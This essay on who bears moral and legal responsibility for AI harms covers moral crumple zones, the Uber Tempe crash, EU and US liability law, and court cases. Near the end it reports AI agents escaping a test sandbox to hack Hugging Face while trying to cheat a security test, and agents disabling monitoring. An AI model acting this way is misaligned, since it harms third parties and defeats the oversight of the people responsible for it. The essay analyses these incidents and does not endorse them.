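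Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the model to the people who label data for AI systems. She draws on *Feeding the Machine* (2024) by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, which describes data workers, particularly in East Africa and South-East Asia, who have short contracts and work very long hours for pay at or below subsistence level. Clients can easily move the work to another country because it needs little equipment, so workers who demand more risk losing their jobs. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, compares OpenAI to Nike. OpenAI disclaimed responsibility for the conditions of data labellers because a subcontractor employed them, and Nike had once said the same about its shoe factories.

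Buddeberg thinks the injustice may be harder to fight in AI than in clothing, because few users know how much human labour goes into an AI system and because avoiding AI is harder than buying fewer clothes. She argues that people share a responsibility to uncover such problems and discuss them in public, an idea she takes from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. She recommends transnational unions, stricter regulation and companies in which workers have more say. She doubts that these efforts will succeed soon, but holds that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success.

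Thompson's writing suggests the objection that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything. Young answers that some people have more to do than others. An AI company that buys labelled data can insist on better pay in its contracts, while a student who uses a chatbot can do little more than support the workers' campaign. But her model has no standard for how much is enough, so a company could sign a pledge, change nothing else and claim to have done its share. It is also the wrong model for Paul's injury, because an inquiry can identify the people who left out a note, skipped a test and misread a delay. Young meant the model to supplement blame and liability, so a hospital would be misusing it if its answer to Paul was that society shares responsibility for AI.

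## The human supervisor who takes the blame

When many people contribute to a harm, the blame may spread so thinly that nobody bears much of it, or it may fall on one person, usually whoever was operating the system when it failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

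One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite repeated trouble with a clogged pipe.

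The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

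Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes in both cases, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the errors of designers and managers. She also discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the operators. The public heard about these accidents only after months of inquiry, and the technicians had almost no way to see that anything was wrong. Elish infers that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Her cases also suggest that one is more likely to form when the operator seems to have had a chance to intervene, but a few famous accidents cannot show how often moral crumple zones occur.

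### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives these times:

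| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The software registers that a collision is imminent, too late to avoid it within its braking limits |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez starts to steer left |
| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

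The software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out where she was going. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. Uber's engineers had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. In that situation they relied on the driver. Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

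Early reports did not establish whether Vasquez had been looking at the screen she used to monitor the car. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

The investigators also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had helped create the conditions for Vasquez's distraction. Uber had not done enough about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings it had of its drivers. The NTSB listed these failures as contributing to the crash, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a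 crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

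The NTSB states that it does not assign fault, so "probable cause" was not a verdict on Vasquez. But readers may take the phrase to mean that she was a more important cause than the company. The NESS test could count both her distraction and Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's braking as causes, without ranking them.

### Was the driver's duty fair?

A fair role-responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Vasquez's duty was clear enough, since she knew she had to watch the road. It also suited the context, because the software was experimental and Uber expected it to fail sometimes.

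Whether she could have met the duty depends on the length of time considered. Almost any driver can watch a road for six seconds, but it is much harder to watch for hours while a car drives itself along the same 11-mile loop. Research on pilots that Elish cites found that awareness generally falls as automation increases. The duty may also have conflicted with her other tasks. The NTSB found that removing the second person increased the demands on the one who remained, although a new tablet display had made monitoring simpler.

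So Uber gave Vasquez a duty that people predictably fail at and then did little to help her perform it. That is a good reason to blame Uber, but it does not clear Vasquez. She started a television show, which is much harder to excuse than letting her attention drift after an hour of monotony. She also differs from the remote operator of the crewless ship, who had lost her connection and could not have steered. Vasquez deserved some blame, but the term "moral crumple zone" still fits her case because she alone faced punishment for a crash that was also in large part her employer's fault.

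Elish reports that Google changed the focus of its self-driving programme after deciding it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which a car does all the driving except in the most difficult or unexpected situations. Tesla, by contrast, continued to require drivers to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel.

### Whom the public blames

Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault". Experiments suggest that many people would share this instinct. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car, with one driving and the other able to step in. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human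 or the machine, but if both did, they blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient about faulty software, and suggested that governments set safety standards instead of leaving this to the courts.

The Tempe crash involved two mistakes, so this finding fits it well. But participants might have had a sensible reason for their answers, since a human can be careless, while a machine that misreads a sensor has no attitude to resent. A fairer test is whether people make allowances for a driver who could hardly have prevented the crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the car or its manufacturer.

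In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (2022), however, Liu and Du found that people assigned more blame when automation caused a crash than when a human caused a similar one. This result is compatible with the others, because people may blame a machine harshly when it fails alone but shift the blame to a human when there is one to blame. If so, putting a supervisor in the car protects its manufacturer even when the supervisor is of little use. All three studies used invented stories, though, and a juror who hears weeks of evidence about a company may reach a different judgement.

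### Liability sinks in medicine

Doctors may soon be in a position like the safety driver's. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton et al., 2024) considers a common arrangement in which an AI system recommends a treatment and a doctor makes the final decision. The doctor may become little more than a check on the recommendation, without understanding how the system reached it, but may still be legally responsible if the patient is harmed. A "liability sink" absorbs legal liability, whereas Elish's term also covers moral blame and is mainly about public perception.

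A lawyer can challenge a doctor for following a bad AI recommendation or for overriding a good one. Medical Economics (2025) describes a brief in *JAMA Health Forum* warning that AI meant to help doctors could increase both their liability risk and their emotional strain. The brief predicts more burnout and medical errors unless health systems and lawmakers give doctors better support. A white paper from the MPS Foundation also describes clinicians as worried about the effect of AI on their decisions and their licences. These warnings about what could happen do not show that courts are already treating doctors unfairly.

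### Meaningful human control

If a person in the driver's seat is not enough, what would count as real control? In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
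- **Tracing:** its conduct can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the system at the moment it acts. A lift meets the tracking condition if its doors reopen when someone is standing between them, because its builders wanted it not to crush anyone. Uber's car failed this condition because, although everyone involved wanted it not to hit people, its software did not respond properly to a person crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

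The tracing condition is harder to apply to Tempe. Uber's engineers understood the software's limits much better than Vasquez did, but she was expected to make up for them. Even a well-trained driver who accepts responsibility for the car, and so might seem to meet the condition, could end up in a moral crumple zone. She could know exactly what was wrong with the car and have only one second to correct it. The proposal is therefore most useful when companies apply both conditions together, before they decide what to ask of the driver. It gives no exact measure of how much tracking or understanding is enough.

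### Why requiring human oversight often fails

Many laws nevertheless rely on a human supervisor. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned fully automated decisions, while others required that an official be able to override the algorithm or that the oversight be "meaningful".

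Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require. They tend to defer to algorithms when they should not, and when they override one, they often make the decision worse. Second, the policies make it easier to adopt a bad algorithm, because an agency can point to the official who is supposed to catch the algorithm's errors. When she misses one, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame her.

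An official can also lose influence without noticing. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, a technology executive, describes a recruiter who approves an AI system's shortlist. She makes the final choice, but the system has already determined which applicants she will see. If the hospital's hiring program ranks a nurse 200th, the ward manager may never read the application she is supposedly responsible for judging.

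Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it. This process would be slow. Officials without algorithms also make many mistakes, so an agency should compare the whole arrangement with the one it would replace. But Green is right that an agency should not count a supervisor as a safeguard until it has tested whether she can catch errors. Uber could have tested this by watching its own recordings.

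### Workers who explain what they did not decide

The same problem reaches people who supervise nothing. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who had regularly used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers sorted the systems into three roles:

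| Role of the AI system | Example | The worker's position |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software that flags possible abnormalities in scans | A radiologist makes the decision and answers for it |
| Arbiter | Software that approves or refuses loans | A banker explains a decision she did not make |
| Manager | Software that assigns shifts and tasks | A worker follows the software or justifies departing from it |

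The bankers had become what the study calls "explainers-of-record". One said that customers ask her why they were refused because "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." Another saw the system accept one applicant and refuse his friend, whose circumstances were very similar, and could only apologise. Some knew of bankruptcies that had followed a medical problem or a natural disaster, but had few ways to enter this information into the system.

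Workers whose software assigned tasks had little to explain when they followed its recommendations, but a recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". This pressure gives employees a reason to accept a recommendation they doubt, which makes them weaker supervisors.

Lee and colleagues call the mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers must answer for outcomes that an AI system has partly or wholly decided. Nearly all the examples of each role the system played came from a single industry, so the study cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the industry. The researchers did not interview the people who chose or designed the systems, or the customers and patients affected by them. Having to explain a decision is also less serious than being punished for it. The bankers faced awkward conversations,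 but nothing in the study suggests that any of them lost a job or went to court over a refused loan.

They wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could change, and they wanted a way to correct the system when it missed something. A bank that provided both would make explanations of refusals more honest and less unpleasant to give.

### Does every AI agent need a human owner?

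AI agents make supervision harder still. They can act faster than people can intervene, according to an article on AIhub, a website about AI research. They may also divide a task among several models and tools. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that a paper in the journal *Digital Society* uses "responsibility cascade" for the gradual loss of moral responsibility from one step of such a workflow to the next. If each step looks acceptable to whoever reviews it, nobody may feel responsible for the result. This is the problem of many hands again, except that software does some of the work.

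*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service of AI agents and found that the terms make users responsible for the output, however much the agent did by itself. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether an agent's owner, the user who triggered its action or the organisation that deployed it should answer for what it does. The paper adds that current agents lack basic conditions for settling this, such as a reliable way to verify identity.

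More companies will soon face the question. In a survey reported in BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025), 10% of organisations had given AI decision-making powers, and respondents expected the figure to reach 35% in three years.

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consulting firm BCG asked a panel of experts whether responsible governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed that it will, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. As SmarterArticles reports, the law professor Simon Chesterman warned that talk of agents "deciding" helps firms and governments avoid responsibility. He described the result as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University disagreed that such governance necessarily fails. These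 answers are expert opinions and don't show which arrangements work.

The organisers recommended that companies name a human who is accountable for every decision. They also recommended governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles objects that naming someone is much easier than governing a system well, so companies may only name someone. That person could then become the next moral crumple zone.

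A defender of named owners can reply that one is still better than none. Someone harmed by an agent needs to know whom to contact, and an owner who expects questions has a reason to look for problems early. Thompson's case for appointing overseers supports this reply.

The reply is sound if the owner has enough power over the agent. Suppose a hospital lets an agent cancel appointments and names a booking clerk as its owner. She did not choose the agent, cannot change its permissions and sees its cancellations only the next morning. Patients would know whom to blame, but she could not prevent the next mistake. Naming her might even make patients less safe, because managers could assume that she was dealing with the risk. Naming the director who approved the agent would be more useful, provided that she can restrict it or switch it off.

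Even the director should not be held responsible for everything. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* suggests recording separately who started an action, who approved the plan, who carried it out and who put the result into use. The hospital could use such a record to show that the director gave the agent too much access, or that the developer did not disclose a known fault. The clerk could still answer the phone, as long as nobody takes that to mean the clerk is to blame.

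## Legal liability for harm caused by AI

A hospital's AI agent cancels a patient's operation by mistake, and she loses three months' pay while she waits for a new date. The booking clerk could not have prevented this and the director took sensible precautions, so perhaps neither deserves blame. Liability law determines whether anyone must still compensate her, and some of its rules make a company pay even when nobody there was at fault.

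### Negligence, defective products and employees' mistakes

Three forms of liability matter most for AI. They differ in what the injured person, called the claimant, has to prove:

| Form of liability | What the claimant has to prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care and did not take reasonable care, and this caused her foreseeable harm |
| Strict product liability | The defendant supplied a defective product, and the defect caused her harm |
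| Vicarious liability | The defendant's employee committed a legal wrong against her in the course of the job |

Negligence is the closest of these to moral blame, but a person can be negligent without deserving blame. Courts compare a defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, and someone who did her best may still fall short of that standard. Paul would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested the triage model separately on patients with diabetes, and that this test would have saved his leg.

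Under strict product liability, a bottler must pay if a defective bottle explodes in a customer's hand, however carefully it inspected its bottles. American courts recognise defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. An exploding bottle usually has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from the others on the line. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so claims about AI mostly concern design and warnings. Many courts treat a design as defective only if its risks outweigh its benefits or a safer design was reasonably available. This test is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care, so liability for a design is less strict than liability for a manufacturing defect.

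Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer chose, trained and supervised her well. It does not fit AI agents neatly, because an AI agent is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong when it has no legal duties to breach. If a clerk carelessly cancels a patient's operation, the hospital may have to pay because it employs her. If the hospital replaces her with an AI agent that makes the same mistake, the patient may have to prove that the hospital was careless or that the software was defective. A legislature could remove this difference by making the hospital pay whenever its AI agent does something that would be negligent if a clerk did it.

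### The Hand formula

The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In 1947 he had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose and sank had been careless to leave it with nobody on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

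Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $200,000 and would remove a 1% chance that its product will cause a $50 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000, which is more than the safeguard costs, so the company is negligent if it leaves the safeguard out. If the safeguard would only reduce the chance from 1% to 0.7%, it would prevent an expected loss of $150,000, and leaving it out would not be negligent.

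Now suppose the company is strictly liable and must pay for the loss whatever care it took. It still has a good reason to buy the first safeguard, because spending $200,000 saves it an expected $500,000 in damages. The two rules therefore encourage the same precaution. They differ when a precaution is not worth its price, for example because it costs $600,000:

| Cost of the safeguard | Is leaving it out negligent? | Who bears a $50 million loss under negligence? | Who bears it under strict liability? |
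|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Yes | The company | The company |
| $600,000 | No | The victims | The company |

In the second row, a sensible company leaves the safeguard out under either rule and does nothing wrong. Under negligence, its victims bear the cost of any resulting harm. Strict liability makes the company pay instead, so it has to count the expected cost when deciding how widely to sell the product, or whether to sell it at all.

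Courts rarely calculate like this, and many people object to weighing injuries against money. The formula also requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new AI agent will do something its developer has never seen. Strict liability leaves that estimate to the company, which knows more about its product than a judge does, but the estimate is still uncertain.

### Europe's new product liability rules

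Strict liability in the European Union clearly covers AI products that first go on sale or into service from 9 December 2026. The change comes from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law and treats software as a product like any other, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a legal news item, the directive's preamble treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on another firm's product also counts as the manufacturer.

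A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but gets help with each difficult step.

First, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must do so if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, but only as far as disclosure is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

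The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

- the company does not disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link because the technology is complex, she only has to show that it is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden sees them as a reversal of the burden of proof in practice, and that terms such as "excessive difficulty" are undefined, so courts will have to decide how much the presumptions help claimants.

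Suppose the developer first puts Paul's triage model on the market in 2027. Paul would not have to show that the developer was careless. He could ask for the model's test results, and if they did not explain why it ranked him so low, he could argue that a defect was likely. The developer might reply that the model learned the rule about diabetes after the sale. Companies can normally escape liability for a defect that arises after the sale, but not if it comes from software they still control, for instance because they can send updates.

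The developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is harder to prove than reasonable care. A separate test on patients with diabetes would have revealed the harmful rule, so the defence would probably fail even if no other developer ran such tests. It might succeed if the rule depended on an obscure combination of 20 measurements. Member states may exclude this defence under certain conditions, and Finland plans to keep doing so. A victim in Finland could therefore receive compensation when a victim of the same defect in Germany would receive none.

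Two other rules address the problem of many hands. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so Paul could claim the full amount from any one of them and leave that company to recover the others' shares from them. A company also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so terms of service that make users responsible for whatever an AI agent does would not defeat such a claim.

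### How far member states have got

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass those for the Product Liability Directive. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no progress that the law firm knew of.

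At least two more countries have since passed laws implementing the directive. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, lists a new law in Slovakia. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. In late November, however, Wolf Theiss still listed the laws of Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished.

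Delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country without a new law, an injured person would have to rely mainly on the old rules, perhaps with a claim against the state for the delay. Bulgaria's draft would deal with this by applying to products marketed after 8 December even if parliament passes it later.

### What the directive does not cover

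The directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that it also does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. The nurse whom a hiring program rejects and a bank customer whose AI agent makes a bad trade would therefore have to rely on other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear such trading losses, and notes that the directive covers injuries caused by an agent but not lost money.

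A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring fault-based claims for harm caused by AI systems. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some circumstances, that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

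*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a renewed debate in the European Parliament in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, and one of them, Kim van Sparrentak, compared a harmful model to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the act cannot replace liability rules, because a duty to assess a system before release does not by itself compensate someone the system later harms.

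### California and Texas

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), enacted in October and in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the whole supply chain, so neither the hospital nor its software supplier could use this argument against Paul.

The law does not make either of them strictly liable. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. The foreseeability defence could bring back much of the argument the law excludes, because a developer that may not argue that its agent acted autonomously can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to act that way. Unlike the excluded argument, this one requires evidence about what the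 developer knew and tested.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, uses a test based on intent. It prohibits, for example, developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation.

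The Texas act requires intent, so it would apply to someone who built a chatbot to promote suicide, but not to an engineer like Clara, who skipped a safety check to start her holiday and wished nobody harm. Her victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Most of the harms discussed so far came from carelessness, bad incentives or bad luck, so the act leaves them to other laws too.

### A chatbot and a hiring program in court

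Air Canada tried something close to the defence that California has now barred. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. He bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Another page of the website gave the correct rule.

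In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

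The tribunal made an ordinary finding of negligence and did not need a theory of machine responsibility to reach it. The decision does not bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal. The case was also easy, because the airline knew its own policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it.

*Mobley v. Workday* is a lawsuit against Workday, which develops software that other companies use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

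Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main claims to go ahead, reasoning that employers had handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting applicants, and that Workday could be liable as their agent. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and here the term refers to the company, not the software. The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but not the claim that the software had an unequal effect. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

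These rulings allowed the claims to go ahead but did not find that Workday had discriminated, which the company denies. If a software company can be liable for screening applicants on a hospital's behalf, it cannot treat discrimination as only the hospital's problem. The surviving claims do not require intent, so the nurse could bring one even if nobody had noticed how the program treated time spent raising children.

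### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a security test.

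This comes close to the case that worried Sparrow, because the agents pursued an aim that nobody at OpenAI had given them. Liability does not depend on whether the agents could deserve blame. If Hugging Face sued for negligence in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying its agents had acted autonomously. It could argue that the attack was unforeseeable, but a company that tests hacking skills in a sealed environment presumably does so because it knows those skills could be dangerous outside it.

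The European directive would not help Hugging Face, because it compensates people, not companies, and a manufacturer can avoid liability for a product it has not yet put on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that it knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, endangering the public enough to create a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he called the hack one of 80 known incidents and the "predictable result" of a culture that puts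 growth before safety.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It added that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

The first part of this reply is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness. In 1932 Learned Hand found the owners of two tugboats at fault for not providing working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Besides, if every lab knows that its agents misbehave, the next incident is easier to foresee. The reply is stronger as a complaint about fairness, because a state that sues only one of several equally careless companies mainly helps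 the others.

The suit also relies on OpenAI's own publications, including its report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. That is legitimate evidence, but companies may publish less if they expect prosecutors to quote them. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, because companies would then also take a risk by staying silent.

Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the break-in. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users and others, and relies on more forms of liability:

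| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Alleged harm | The break-in and continuing danger to the public | Suicides, violence, addiction and cognitive decline |
| Main legal grounds | Public nuisance and misleading statements | The same, plus negligence, gross negligence and strict product liability |
| What the state wants | Changed practices and surrender of profits | Damages, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation |

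The forms of liability overlap in the Florida complaint, which uses most of the same facts to support each one. The negligence claim alleges that OpenAI failed to design ChatGPT safely, test it adequately or warn people of its risks. The strict liability claim alleges that ChatGPT is a product, that it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and that a safer design was feasible. The gross negligence claim adds that OpenAI ignored warnings from its own scientists and that Altman personally pushed out a model without enough safety review. This last claim comes closest to moral blame, and the state has reserved the right to seek punitive damages for it.

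Florida will have to connect ChatGPT's replies to violence or self-harm that a person carried out. It also has to establish that a chatbot is a product, which American courts are still deciding, whereas the European directive's definition of a product covers chatbots. California can easily connect OpenAI's agents to the attack, but the victim it can name is another company, so it has to show that unsafe development also endangers the public.

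### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Some researchers think older law offers a better model for AI agents. Farrar describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They take their categories from medieval English law on animals, which they describe as a practical way to manage risk and not a moral judgement on the animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation answers for them:

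| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly does |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian": a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers copy and change |
| High risk | "Pit bull": a system that helps rank emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

Liability for harm caused by AI can be compared to how people treat different animals. Owners of AI systems that resemble Pomeranians must correct mistakes and compensate people who are harmed. Systems that resemble pit bulls need closer regulation. People mostly tolerate foxes, though the creator of a fox-like system could be liable for sharing it maliciously or with extreme carelessness. In medieval England, people hunted wolves down because nobody could control them.

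The scheme is most helpful in showing that danger and lack of an owner are separate problems. Paul's triage model is a pit bull, dangerous but owned, and its maker and the hospital are both easy to find. But a company's conduct can move a system from one category to another. Farrar describes the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents that carried it out had an obvious owner. OpenAI built them, ran them and chose the sandbox they escaped from. If losing control of an agent turned it into a wolf for which nobody was liable, the company with the weakest containment would benefit most.

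The common law of animals has a better rule for this case. Someone who keeps a wild animal is strictly liable if it escapes and hurts people, however strong the cage. A dog's owner traditionally had to pay only if she knew it was dangerous, for instance because it had already bitten someone. By analogy, a developer could be strictly liable from the start for agents with dangerous abilities such as hacking, and liable for an ordinary agent once the developer had reason to know that it tended to behave dangerously. A public authority would still need the power to shut down agents that have no owner.

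### Should an AI system be a legal person?

Another way to deal with an agent that has no owner is to let victims sue the agent. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, make contracts and owe damages. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating an "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and it did not become law. Idaho and Utah have since barred legal personhood for AI.

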